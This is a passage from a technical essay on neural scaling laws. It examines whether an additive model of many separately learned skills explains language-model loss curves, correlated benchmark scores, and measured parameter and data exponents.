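The formula for the unlearned share of use, 0.954 · n^−0.083 for the Pythia models, also gives the length of the list. The share falls to a half at n ≈ 2,400, so 2,400 skills would cover half of all use, but it falls to a tenth only at about 6 × 10^11. The table also shows what happens if the slope is off by 0.2:

| Share of all use covered | Skills needed at α = 0.083 | Skills needed at α = 0.283 |
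|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2,400 | 7 |
| 75% | 10 million | 77 |
| 90% | 6 × 10^11 | 2,000 |
| 99% | 7 × 10^23 | 7 million |

An error that looks small on a graph of frequencies can change the length of the list of skills by a factor of hundreds of millions.

The lists of skills that people write are far shorter than the list an additive model needs. *From Isolated Tasks to Structured Capabilities* (Fang, Wo and colleagues, 2026) divides the abilities of language models into 14 domains, such as memory, reasoning and planning, with 91 subskills. The domains are allowed to overlap, and one task may draw on several. An additive model's list would have hundreds of billions of separate skills, most of them too specific to have a name. At 1,000 parameters per skill, the largest Pythia model would have room for 12 million of them and would lack the skill for a quarter of its predictions.

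If the list is finite and ends at rank K, the sum of missing skills stops there, and the reducible loss is proportional to

n^−α − K^−α

This is close to a power law only while n is much smaller than K. The apparent exponent at n is α/(1 − (n/K)^α). With α = 0.083, it is 0.12 when the model has learned a millionth of the list, 0.19 at a thousandth and 0.48 at a tenth. It stays within 10 percent of α only if the list is at least about 3.5 trillion times as long as the part the model has learned. With α = 0.4, the list needs to be only 400 times as long.

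In practice, this bend could go unnoticed. The term K^−α is a constant, so in a fit to the total loss it lowers the estimated floor. Suppose the true floor is 1.7, the reducible loss is 2 · (n^−0.083 − K^−0.083), and the list has a billion skills. The losses then follow a perfect power law with an apparent floor of 1.34, until the model has learned every skill and the loss stops falling at 1.7. Researchers could see the effect of a finite list in the parity experiments because they knew that the floor was zero, but nobody knows the floor for text.

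### The same game in eight languages

The claim that all models share one list of skills is hard to defend even for a single model. In *Skill Issue*, Cheng, Gaber and colleagues (2026) had copies of the same model play each other at six simple games, with each copy reading the game in one of eight languages. The rules, boards and possible moves were the same in every language. If the model had one skill for each game, the language should have made no difference.

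Changing the language often made a large difference to performance. In the game of Nim, players take objects from piles, and a short calculation gives the winning move. Qwen3-4B made the best opening move 80.8 percent of the time in English, 24.6 percent in French and 4.0 percent in Hebrew. Its written reasoning mentioned the winning strategy about as often in French as in English, so mentioning the strategy did not guarantee being able to use it. Gemma-4-E4B made the best opening move more than 99 percent of the time in every language. A list of skills could therefore include playing Nim as a single item for Gemma, but would have to split it by language for Qwen.

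A model that does poorly in one language may still have the skill, though. At tic-tac-toe, Gemma did worst in German, where its share of wins minus its share of losses was −0.22, compared with +0.25 in English. When it read the game in German but reasoned in English, it scored +0.20, closing 89 percent of the gap. All three models tested had only 3 to 4 billion parameters, and the differences may be smaller in larger models.

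One could keep the additive model by counting each language version as a separate skill. The versions would then have different frequencies, and the models tended to play better in languages with more text on the web. But all three models played better in Malay than in Hebrew, even though Malay has less text on the web. Cheng and colleagues suggest that Malay benefits from sharing the Latin script with English and other common languages. If so, the skills would not be independent.

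Different models may learn about the same subjects but process them differently. *What, Where, and How* (2026) compares two models trained on computer code and finds that largely the same concepts have dedicated circuits in both. However, the models process these concepts at different depths and build up the circuits differently from layer to layer.

### Strategies that replace one another

A typist who learns to use all ten fingers stops typing with two. If language models learn this way, larger or longer-trained models have new skills in place of some old ones, not just in addition to them.

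*The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (Singh, Chan and colleagues, 2023) describes a clear case of one strategy replacing another. The networks saw eight handwritten characters with labels, followed by a ninth character to label. A network could find a matching character among the eight and copy its label, which is called in-context learning. It could also memorize the labels, because they stayed the same throughout training. To find out which strategy a network used, the researchers tested it on sequences with new, randomly assigned labels, where only in-context learning works. Accuracy on these sequences rose and then fell, while the training loss kept falling.

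The decline occurred in networks of every depth tested. An earlier experiment with the same settings did not show it because the experiment stopped before accuracy peaked. Penalizing large weights seemed to prevent the decline. The decline came later when some characters were moderately more common than others, as words are in ordinary text.

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, examined a smaller, two-layer network. The strategy that replaced in-context learning was a hybrid, in which the network chose among the labels in the sequence but used its memory to decide which one belonged to the character. During the switch, the second layer hardly changed, while attention heads in the first layer that had attended to the previous item began attending to their own position. In-context learning emerged quickly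 only because the hybrid was slowly developing the parts that both strategies use. When the final character was an exact copy of one in the sequence, in-context learning did not fade, so which strategy lasts depends on the data.

Replacement can also go in the other direction. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) cites grokking, where a network first memorizes the answers to arithmetic problems and later switches to a general method.

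Language models also show signs of replacement. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) tracks heads that help a model infer a task from examples. Many began as induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came next. These heads gradually stopped doing this, but others remained induction heads, so the model may not have lost the ability to copy.

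The loss can follow a smooth scaling law even when one strategy replaces another in this way. Suppose that one strategy reduces the loss on a task from 1 to 0.3, and a later one reduces it to 0.1. The loss falls at each step, even though the later strategy, like any skill that can substitute for another, makes no fixed contribution of its own. An ability can also disappear along with the old strategy without raising the training loss, if the training data never require it. This happened in the 2023 experiment, where the networks lost the ability to handle new labels. A forecast that only adds skills as the loss falls would have missed that change.

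### What stays the same as models grow

In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) found little sign of such losses in Pythia models. They tracked four simple tasks, including completing a sentence with the right name and making a verb agree with its subject. Models generally kept an ability once they had learned it, though the smallest model got worse at verb agreement late in training. Individual attention heads sometimes stopped contributing and others took over their function, but the overall method for the name task stayed the same, and it was similar in models of very different sizes. Because the researchers chose tasks that small models can learn, the results are only weak evidence of whether large models add new skills in the same orderly way.

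*Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) compared more than 1,400 saved copies of models, which covered three architectures and ranged from 14 million to 12 billion parameters. All the models went through the same phases during training. Their predictions first came to resemble the overall frequencies of single words, then the frequencies of words given the previous word, and then the frequencies of words given longer sequences of preceding words. This fits the earlier finding that models learn tasks in a similar order.

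But the later phases also partly replaced the earlier ones. As a model's predictions came closer to the frequencies for longer sequences, they moved away from the frequencies for single words, and moved further in larger models. The models still gave common words more probability than the frequencies for longer sequences would justify.

The habit can even become a weakness that grows with size. Michaelov and colleagues cite two studies from 2023 in which larger models still completed familiar phrases when they should not have, and in some cases may have done so more often. For example, a model asked to copy "a bird in the hand is worth two in the tree" might write "bush" instead of "tree". These studies are too old to show whether the largest current models still make such mistakes. Performance that declines from one model size to the next may also recover at larger sizes. On the hardest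 benchmark questions, it got worse as models grew and then improved.

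## What correlated benchmark scores say about separate skills

Language models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others. Pupils' marks and intelligence test scores follow the same pattern, and in 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman proposed that a single general ability explained it. Several researchers have found a general factor in language models, which is a single statistical dimension that accounts for most of the differences between models across many benchmarks. This finding seems to count against the idea that models have many separate skills.

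### How factor analysis works

Suppose that four models take four tests and get these percentages right:

| Model | Algebra | Geometry | History | Geography |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 39 | 31 | 40 | 34 |
| B | 43 | 27 | 60 | 58 |
| C | 47 | 43 | 70 | 62 |
| D | 71 | 59 | 70 | 66 |

Algebra and geometry scores have a correlation of 0.94, where 1 means they rise and fall in exact proportion and 0 means they have no linear relation. History and geography scores have a correlation of 0.98. The four mixed pairs, such as algebra and history, have correlations between 0.61 and 0.68.

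Factor analysis explains such correlations by a few hidden quantities, called factors. Each model has a level on each factor, and each test has a loading, which measures how strongly the factor affects the test score. With all scores put on a common scale, the formula for two factors is

score = loading 1 × factor 1 + loading 2 × factor 2 + error

where every test has its own error. If the factors are uncorrelated, one can calculate the correlation between two tests by multiplying their loadings on each factor and adding up the products.

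If all four tests have a loading of 0.8 on a general factor, that factor alone gives every pair a correlation of 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. A mathematics factor with loadings of 0.55 raises the correlation between algebra and geometry by 0.30, to 0.94. A factual factor with loadings of 0.58 raises the correlation between history and geography by 0.34, to 0.98. Both totals match the table.

Two factors can do almost as well without a general one. Let the mathematics tests load 0.90 on factor 1 and 0.35 on factor 2, and the factual tests 0.36 on factor 1 and 0.92 on factor 2. The correlations come out at 0.93, 0.98 and 0.65. Whether an analysis contains a general factor therefore depends partly on how the researcher chooses to describe the correlations. (Four models are also far too few for a real analysis.)

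### One factor, three factors, eight factors

The argument against separate skills is that benchmark scores rise and fall together. If skills were independent, a model's algebra score would not help predict its history score.

Burnell and colleagues ran the first factor analysis of language models in 2023, with 29 models and 27 tasks. They found three factors, which they named comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. The sample was small and the fit was poor by the usual standards of social science. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, points out that the largest factor, comprehension, correlated at 0.70 with the logarithm of parameter count.

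A year later, Ilić and Gignac analysed the scores of 591 models from a public leaderboard. They first tried to explain the scores with a set of abilities taken from a theory of human intelligence, including fluid reasoning and quantitative knowledge, but could not get an acceptable fit. Their final statistical model had a general factor, which they called "artificial general ability", that accounted for about 66 percent of the variance in the scores.

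The strongest result for a single factor comes from Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*. They found one factor in the scores of 156 models on ten widely used benchmarks, and it accounted for 75 percent of the variance. Every benchmark loaded above 0.76 on this factor, so the factor alone would make any two benchmarks correlate at 0.58 or more.

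In *From Benchmarks to Skills*, Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025) found eight factors in the scores of 60 models on 44 tasks. They call these factors skills, including long-document comprehension, domain question answering and graduate-level reasoning. Some tasks that look alike belong to different factors. For example, two sets of factual questions fall under different factors because one requires derivations in physics and the other mainly requires finding evidence in a text.

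The findings of one factor and eight factors are compatible because the studies used different tasks and methods. Haznitrama and colleagues used ten broad benchmarks and kept a factor only if it explained more variance than would be expected from random data. Maimon and colleagues used many narrower tasks and kept enough factors to explain 85 percent of the variance. They also assumed the factors were uncorrelated and did not test for a general factor. This kind of analysis can spread a general factor across all the others, as in the example with algebra and history.

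The eight factors are fairly stable. When Maimon and colleagues left out 30 percent of the models at random, the factors rotated by less than 14 degrees. But some of the skills merged or disappeared when they used six or seven factors, and Maimon and colleagues do not claim that eight is the one correct number. The factors' names may also be misleading. The exam benchmark MMLU has its highest loading on a factor named for entailment and bias. No task loads more than 0.38 on the factor for social and ethical judgment, so that factor explains at most 14 percent of the variance on any task.

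### A general factor from separate skills

The argument from correlated scores relies on confusing two kinds of independence. In the additive model, skills are independent, meaning that none requires, helps or hinders another. The argument works only if this also means that, across a collection of models, those with one skill are no more likely than the rest to have another. But two things can correlate without affecting each other. Among primary school children, for example, shoe size and vocabulary correlate strongly because both increase with age.

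For language models, the counterpart of age is the number of skills learned. Take the additive model with α = 0.4, in which models learn skills from most to least used. Let one test use only the skills with odd ranks (1, 3, 5 and so on) and another only those with even ranks. The share of each test that a model can answer is then:

| Skills learned | Test of odd-ranked skills | Test of even-ranked skills |
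|---|---|---|
| 10 | 74% | 59% |
| 100 | 90% | 83% |
| 1,000 | 96% | 93% |

The two tests share no skills, yet their scores correlate at more than 0.99. An additive model therefore predicts a general factor, so finding one is not evidence against the model.

The size of the factor also depends on which models are in the sample. Suppose that differences in how many skills the models have spread the scores on each test by 15 points (one standard deviation), and that influences specific to each test add an independent spread of 10 points. The tests then correlate at 15²/(15² + 10²), or 0.69. Among models of more similar strength, where the first spread is only 5 points, they correlate at 0.20, even though the skills are the same. The 75 percent that Haznitrama and colleagues found therefore partly reflects how much the 156 models differ in overall strength.

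Factor analysis can also find several factors when all models learn skills in the same order. Suppose four models of increasing size score 60, 95, 99 and 100 percent on an easy test and 0, 2, 30 and 90 percent on a hard one, and both scores depend only on how many skills a model has learned. Both tests rank the models in the same order, but scores rise mostly among the smaller models on the easy test and among the larger models on the hard one. The correlation is therefore only 0.57, and a factor analysis could easily assign the tests to different factors.

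Kearns analysed 4,395 models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult language and logic puzzles, and interpreted the three largest factors as separate capabilities. The first covers tasks such as counting objects, the second includes detecting sarcasm and judging causes, and the third covers keeping track of objects as people swap them. Each factor starts to rise at a larger model size than the one before, so the three may instead be early, middle and late stages in one sequence.

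### How much of it is size

Kearns argues that the general factor is mostly a stand-in for model size. In a standard analysis of the 19 tasks, one factor accounted for 72 percent of the variance that the tasks share, and size explained 47 percent of the differences between models on that factor. Kearns then fitted a curve for each task to predict scores from the number of parameters, and correlated the differences between actual and predicted scores across tasks. The average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48.

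Size therefore explains part of the correlation but leaves much of it unexplained. The number of skills may still account for some of the rest, because parameter count is a poor measure of it. A model trained on ten times as much text as another of the same size should have more skills of every kind. The 4,395 models also amount to far fewer independent cases, because Kearns kept every model with complete results. When Ilić and Gignac removed near-duplicates from an earlier version of the leaderboard, only 591 of 3,862 models remained.

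Kearns goes further and calls the general factor illusory, based on a new statistical model in which a language model's size affects its capabilities, which in turn affect its scores. This analysis replaces the dominant factor with three, which account for 41, 36 and 14 percent of the shared variance. But Kearns also fitted an otherwise identical version without size, and it gave 41, 37 and 14 percent, so including size is very unlikely to be what removed the dominant factor. The likelier cause is that, for both versions, Kearns first converted the scores to a scale on which S-shaped curves become straight lines. Both versions also allow the factors to correlate with one another, and those correlations could hide a general ability.

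### Thomson's overlapping samples

Psychologists have argued since the early twentieth century about whether correlated test scores imply a general ability. In 1916, Godfrey Thomson used dice to produce artificial test scores that seemed to reflect a general ability, although he had not included one. He then developed a theory that the mind has a very large number of small independent elements, that each test draws on a sample of them, and that two tests correlate because their samples overlap.

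The algebra is simple. Suppose there are M elements that vary independently from person to person, and that one test uses a random share a of them and another a share b. The samples have about abM elements in common. Dividing by the geometric mean of the two sample sizes, aM and bM, gives the correlation:

abM / √(aM · bM) = √a · √b

A single general factor would produce the same pattern of correlations if the tests had loadings of √a and √b, where a and b are the fractions of the elements that each test uses. For example, tests that use 64 and 36 percent of the elements would have loadings of 0.8 and 0.6, so they would correlate at 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. No analysis of the correlations alone can distinguish Thomson's elements from Spearman's general ability.

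If its elements are skills, the theory describes benchmarks with polygenic questions, which each draw on several skills. It does not require models to learn skills in a common order, because overlap between benchmarks would produce correlations even among models that had learned equally many skills. But to reach a loading of 0.76, a benchmark would have to draw on 58 percent of all the skills that vary between models. A coding benchmark and a science exam can't share that many narrow facts, so the shared elements would have to be broad skills such as understanding the question, following the required format and keeping track of a long calculation. Overlap may well add to the correlations that a common order of learning produces, but random sampling from billions of narrow skills would hardly explain them alone.

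### Abilities that help each other grow

Thomson assumed that the elements were independent. In 2006, van der Maas and colleagues proposed an explanation called mutualism, which drops that assumption. In their account, a child's abilities start out unrelated, but each one helps others develop. For instance, a larger vocabulary makes it easier to learn from books, and reading enlarges the vocabulary.

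In a simple version with two abilities, each has its own limit, K_1 or K_2, and also gains a share m of the other's level. They settle where

x_1 = K_1 + m · x_2 and x_2 = K_2 + m · x_1

Suppose four learners have limits of 10 and 10, 10 and 6, 6 and 10, and 6 and 6. The two limits are uncorrelated across the learners. With m = 0.5, the learners' final levels are 20 and 20, 17.3 and 14.7, 14.7 and 17.3, and 12 and 12, which correlate at 0.8. The general formula for this correlation is 2m/(1 + m²), so even m = 0.3 gives 0.55.

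If mutualism is the main cause of the correlations between benchmarks, the additive model is wrong about how models learn. The training experiments with formal logic and with Spanish question writing do show that training one skill can improve another. But sharing parameters can also make one skill worse as another improves, which would lower the correlations.

### What would tell the explanations apart

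The explanations make different predictions about models that have learned equally many skills, and about what happens when researchers train a model further on one subject:

| Explanation | Correlation between mathematics and history scores among models with equally many skills | Effect of extra mathematics training on history |
|---|---|---|
| Separate skills learned in a common order | None, or slightly negative | None |
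| Tests that use overlapping skills | Positive | The score rises if the tests share the practised skills |
| Abilities that help each other grow | Positive | The model learns history more easily |

The correlation could be slightly negative in the first case because a network can hold only a limited number of skills. If a network can hold 1,000 skills and its training text contains more mathematics than usual, some of the extra mathematical skills will take the place of non-mathematical ones.

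Kearns's comparison of models of equal size is a weak version of the first test, because the models differ in their training text and in many other ways. A better test would be to train many models of one size on equal amounts of text, vary the mix of subjects, and correlate the benchmark scores. Using the repeated Pythia runs would take less compute, but there are few runs at each size and the differences between them are small.

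For the second test, researchers need to add training in one subject and measure performance in others that share as little as possible with it. They would also have to continue training in those other subjects, because any help with learning them might not be visible until then. The experiments with logic and Spanish are better evidence than any correlation because they changed the training data. But they cover only a few subjects and cannot show how much of a general factor comes from such help.

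### Uneven abilities in current models

Current models are not equally good at everything, even if one factor explains most of the differences between them. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes the company's coding agents as uneven at AI research. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software* (2026) reports that the agents completed 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. They succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs, but failed at 75 percent of complex programming tasks for inference, the process of running a trained model.

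A model with a single general ability would still score higher on easy tasks than on hard ones, so one model's uneven scores across tasks do not show that skills are separate. The unevenness would be evidence of separate skills if different models did poorly on different tasks.

Comparisons with people have a similar limit. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) calls models jagged because they perform at expert level on many challenging tasks but fail at others that most people find simple. Haznitrama and colleagues measured an example with Raven's matrices, a pattern-completion test. People solved only about 44 percent of the puzzles in a text version, compared with 81 percent in pictures in an earlier study, while the models did better with text than with pictures. So different tasks are hard for models and for people, but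 all models could still have the same strengths and weaknesses and differ only in overall level.

The picture version may also be an exception to the general factor. Scores on it correlated at just 0.09 with the models' average on standard benchmarks. But Haznitrama and colleagues tested only ten models on their puzzles, so the true correlation could be above 0.6.

Differences between models of equal overall strength are more informative. Maimon and colleagues compared two models with nearly the same rating (1322 and 1316) on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers. The two models had clearly different profiles on the eight factors.

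*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a larger gap. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tie on a general index that the research group Epoch AI builds from many benchmarks. Hong tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work, including graphic design and planning research projects, and graded them by the standard Epoch expects of its employees. None met that standard, but GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent and Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher. A month earlier, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) had reported an average of 65 percent for the leaders at the time, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra.

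A gap of 17 points is compatible with a strong general factor. Suppose scores on a test have a standard deviation of 20 points across models, and the general factor explains 75 percent of the variance. Among models with the same general level, scores still have a standard deviation of 10 points, and the difference between two such models has a standard deviation of about 14. Almost a quarter of such pairs would differ by 17 points or more, so a general index is least useful for choosing between models that tie on it.

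The gap also doesn't require a separate skill for office work. Real tasks have many steps, and if each step succeeds independently, 99 percent reliability per step gives 82 percent success on a 20-step task, while 98 percent gives only 67 percent. Epoch gives partial credit, so this calculation applies only loosely, but a slight difference in general carefulness could account for much of the gap.

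Differences in a particular subject are harder to explain that way, especially when the model that is better overall does worse in it. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* breaks down Epoch's index for an earlier pair of models. GPT-6 Astra scored 166 overall and Fable 5.1 scored 164, but Fable 5.1 led on software engineering, 167 to 164. GPT-6 Astra's 170 in mathematics was a record.

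These gaps are small, but the same weakness appeared in the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, on a different test. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) used 206 tasks from 11 fields, including chip design, law and biology. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall, but they describe it as bad at software engineering. Two groups using different tasks are unlikely to have found the same weakness by chance, so software engineering ability can evidently lag behind a model's overall level. But both groups measured a broad field of work, which may itself draw on thousands of skills.

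## Whether the predicted scaling exponents match measured ones

Correlated benchmark scores cannot refute the additive model, because it predicts them too. Its scaling exponents are easier to get wrong. Nobody has measured α for language directly, so one cannot check each exponent by itself, but the model ties two of them together. If the parameter exponent is α_N, the data exponent should be

α_N/(α_N + 1)

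The same formula applies to training steps, which grow with data when a model trains on each token once. If a network learns skills one after another, as in the Domino model, the exponent for steps should equal α_N instead.

The two predictions are almost the same when the exponent is small. For the Pythia value of 0.083, they are 0.077 and 0.083. For an exponent of 0.34, they are 0.25 and 0.34, which are far enough apart to test.

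### The Chinchilla runs

In the 2022 study that produced Chinchilla, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 language models, the largest with over 16 billion parameters, to find the best balance between model size and amount of training text. Their fit gave exponents of 0.339 for parameters and 0.285 for data. The additive model predicts 0.253 for data, which is closer to the measured value than the Domino model's prediction.

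That result did not hold when Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) refitted the same formula in *Chinchilla Scaling*. They used 240 of the runs, which they recovered from a published chart by converting each dot's position and colour into numbers. Their exponents were 0.348 for parameters and 0.366 for data, each with a standard error of about 0.02. The additive model now predicts 0.258 for data, which is more than four standard errors too low, while the Domino model's prediction of 0.348 is within one. Hoffmann's team later confirmed that the original optimizer had stopped before it reached the best fit. The original confidence intervals were also so narrow that they would have required about 600,000 training runs.

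Liu and colleagues cite the new fit as evidence for the Domino model, though they don't claim that the model fully describes scaling. Independent skills could still match the measured exponents if they needed different numbers of examples, as Minniti and colleagues assume. But the hundredth skill would then need only about a sixth as many examples as the first, and it is hard to see why rare skills should be so much easier to learn.

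### Other sets of runs

Michaud and colleagues compared their prediction with exponents from several earlier studies. In most of the results from one 2019 study, the data exponent was below the parameter exponent, as they expected. They judged the original Chinchilla fit slightly closer to their prediction than to equal exponents. But they called the evidence "too messy" to decide the matter, and some of the studies may have measured scaling with training steps rather than with data.

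Data from newer training runs are cleaner but no more decisive. In *Skaling*, Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026) fitted the Chinchilla formula to Farseer, a public set of 404 runs, and to SK-Grid, their own set of 134 runs. They also fitted it to only the runs in each set with either a small model or short training.

| Runs | Parameter exponent | Data exponent | Prediction for independent skills | Prediction for skills that take turns |
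|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla, original fit | 0.34 | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| Chinchilla, new fit | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.26 | 0.35 |
| Farseer, full set | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.27 |
| Farseer, cheap runs | 0.39 | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.39 |
| SK-Grid, full set | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| SK-Grid, cheap runs | 0.52 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.52 |

In the full Farseer and SK-Grid sets, the data exponent lies between the two predictions, much as the step exponents of the parity networks did. With only the low-compute runs, SK-Grid comes close to the prediction for independent skills and Farseer falls below it. The models and the text are the same, so the choice of runs alone can change which theory appears to fit better.

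Another test is to change the training data and check whether both exponents change together. In *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) trained two-layer transformers on web text and on text generated by progressively simpler language models, the simplest of which chose each token based only on the previous one. The parameter exponent changed steadily as the text became simpler, while the data exponent stayed near 0.5. In the additive model, a data exponent of 0.5 requires a parameter exponent of exactly 1, and any change in one should change the other. This result is better evidence against the formula than a mismatch in one set of runs, although the networks were small.

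### Why the exponents are so uncertain

The estimated floor has a large effect on the exponent. Take the new Chinchilla fit with unlimited text, where the loss is

1.82 + 482/N^0.348

A model with 100 million parameters has a loss of 2.61, and one with 10 billion has a loss of 1.98. Fitting a power law to these two losses without accounting for the floor gives an exponent of 0.06 instead of 0.35. Barkeshli and colleagues warn that leaving out the floor can reduce an exponent to less than half its correct value.

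The warning matters for the Pythia exponent of 0.083, which Michaud and colleagues report for the mean loss without subtracting a floor. If α were 0.35, the number of skills needed to cover 90 percent of use would fall from about 600 billion to about 400, which is implausibly few for what a language model knows.

Even with a floor, several sets of parameter values can fit the same runs. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) fitted four published sets of runs, including the reconstructed Chinchilla runs, by the standard method. They then searched for other fits that were at least as good and extended the curves to 300 times the largest compute in each set. The resulting estimates of the compute needed to reach the same loss differed by a factor of 14 to 146. Part of the difference came from poor optimization, since the standard fits had errors 2 to 180 percent higher than the best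 fits. But in an artificial example, estimates from two fits within 1 percent of the best possible error still differed by a factor of 75.

A standard error of 0.02 describes how much an exponent would vary with a different sample of runs. It does not cover the choice of formula, fitting method or which runs to include. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of more than 50 papers on scaling laws, finds that such choices can lead to significantly different conclusions.

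### Parameters and text together

In the additive model, training text must grow in proportion to N^(α+1) to make the best use of compute. With α = 0.34, a model with ten times as many parameters needs 22 times as much text. If 20 tokens per parameter is best at 1 billion parameters, 44 is best at 10 billion and 96 at 100 billion.

The Chinchilla runs suggest a constant ratio of about 20 training tokens per parameter. Hoffmann and colleagues found with two of their three methods that training text should grow in proportion to parameters, and the third method agrees once its fit is corrected. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) altered the analysis in several ways and confirmed the original recommendation.

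One likely reason for the mismatch is that larger networks learn more from each example. Larger Pythia models learned to copy repeated sequences earlier on average, although all sizes train on the same text. The additive derivation assumes that every network needs the same number of examples, τ, to learn a skill. If τ instead falls as N^−α, with α = 0.34, a network ten times as large needs 46 percent as many examples. Text then has to grow only in proportion to N, which gives the constant ratio. This change corrects the prediction of how to divide compute between network size and text, but the predicted data exponent for a network of fixed size is still 0.25.

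Videau and colleagues tested how the two resources interact. In the Chinchilla formula they do not, so Videau and colleagues raised the sum of its two terms to a power k:

L(N, D) = E + (A/N^a + B/D^b)^k

When k = 1, the formula is the same as the Chinchilla formula. On SK-Grid, k was 0.31. At that value, unlimited text would lower the loss by 0.24 for a small model whose parameter and data terms both equal 1. It would lower the loss by 0.54 for a larger model whose parameter term is 0.1 and whose data term is still 1.

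The formula predicted the largest SK-Grid runs with an average error of 0.7 percent, compared with 5.2 percent for the Chinchilla formula. On Farseer, k was 0.41, and the formula's error on the very largest runs was only slightly lower than the Chinchilla formula's (2.3 against 2.5 percent). On the Chinchilla runs, k was 0.77, so parameters and text interacted less.

This kind of interaction is consistent with the additive skill model. Researchers used that model to derive a joint law for parameters and unique text. This law is a special case of Videau and colleagues' formula, with k equal to α, so the exponents can be tested again with the new fits. When one resource is plentiful, the loss falls as a power of the other, with exponent a · k for parameters and b · k for data.

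For SK-Grid these exponents are 0.23 and 0.20, and the additive model predicts 0.18 for data, a much better match than before. For Farseer they are 0.13 and 0.16, and the prediction is 0.12. The match is still incomplete, because the skill-based law requires a to be exactly 1 and the SK-Grid fit gave 0.73. The Farseer fit has an estimated floor of only 0.03, which Videau and colleagues do not take literally because k and the floor can compensate for each other as long as no run comes near the true floor.

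The best ratio of text to parameters is easier to test because it can be estimated without fitting a formula. Videau and colleagues did this on Farseer by finding where a 1 percent increase in parameters and a 1 percent increase in text lower the loss equally. The best number of tokens per parameter fell by almost 30 percent for each tenfold increase in compute, whereas the additive model predicts a rise of roughly 30 percent. On SK-Grid, however, the fitted formula gives a rising ratio. Videau and colleagues suspect that learning rates, batch sizes and the mix of text all affect the result, so the best ratio may not be a fixed property of language.

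### Predicting single tasks

In the additive model, two networks that trained on the same text and have the same loss have learned the same skills, so they should get the same score on every benchmark, even if one is larger and the other processed more tokens. This is roughly what happens. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) describes evidence that loss tracks ability across changes in size, architecture and even tokenizer, provided that the training text stays the same. But any theory in which ability depends on a single quantity makes the same prediction, whether or not that quantity is a number of skills.

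A benchmark's mix of skills affects how its score changes as the loss falls. If the mix is the same as in ordinary text, the error rate falls linearly with the reducible loss.

In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) looked at 46 tasks from an earlier study that had reported reliable scaling. They found smooth, predictable improvement on 18 (39 percent). On the other 28, performance got worse with scale, changed direction, was very noisy, showed no trend, or rose suddenly.

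The additive model can explain much of this. It predicts breakthroughs on tasks that need few skills, and a task may show no trend because its skills are too rare for any of the tested models to have learned. Tasks on which larger models do worse are a problem for the additive model, since an extra skill should never hurt performance. But the scoring method may cause some of these declines, for example when a model becomes more confident in a wrong answer before it learns the right one.

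The trends also depend on the experiment. Accuracy on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions, went up and down in one study and followed a clean curve in another, which used a different number of answer options. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed no trend in the second study because the models' losses were too similar. Lourie and colleagues therefore limit their conclusion to current practice, and better measurement might make more tasks predictable.

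They also found that the text used to measure loss can reverse a comparison between models. At the same loss on web text, models trained on the RedPajama collection answered questions about short passages better than models trained on C4, but at the same loss on computer code, the C4 models did better. This makes sense if code and conversation use skills in different proportions, because a model can then have a low loss on code without the skills needed to answer the questions.

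*Sloth* (2024) tries to improve such forecasts by pooling data across model families. One scaling law rarely fits all families, since developers train them differently, and few families have enough models to fit a separate law. Sloth assumes that a model's parameter count and amount of training text determine its level on several hidden skills, which in turn determine its scores on many benchmarks. Forecasts for a new family can then use the relationships between benchmarks found in other families. The skills are continuous dimensions estimated from scores, like the factors in factor analysis. Accurate forecasts would show that benchmarks depend on shared abilities, but not that a model learns those abilities in separate steps.

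### Other ways to get a power law

Other theories also produce power laws, so even matching exponents would not show that the additive model is the right one. Choosing between the theories requires a prediction on which they disagree.

In theories of data geometry, as in Hutter's grid example, the exponent depends on how many dimensions the data really vary in. An experimenter could therefore change the exponent by adding dimensions to the data while keeping every subtask equally frequent. In the additive model, the exponent would not change if the extra dimensions made all skills harder to learn by the same factor.

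Kernel theories describe learners that compare new inputs with old ones by a fixed measure of similarity. Such a learner picks up some patterns quickly and others slowly, in an order set by the kernel's spectrum. The scaling exponent depends on how much of the correct answer lies in the slow patterns, so it would change if the inputs stayed the same but the answers went from smooth functions to jagged ones. The additive model predicts no change if all the new skills are equally hard. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, doubt that kernel theories can explain language models, which learn their own features during training.

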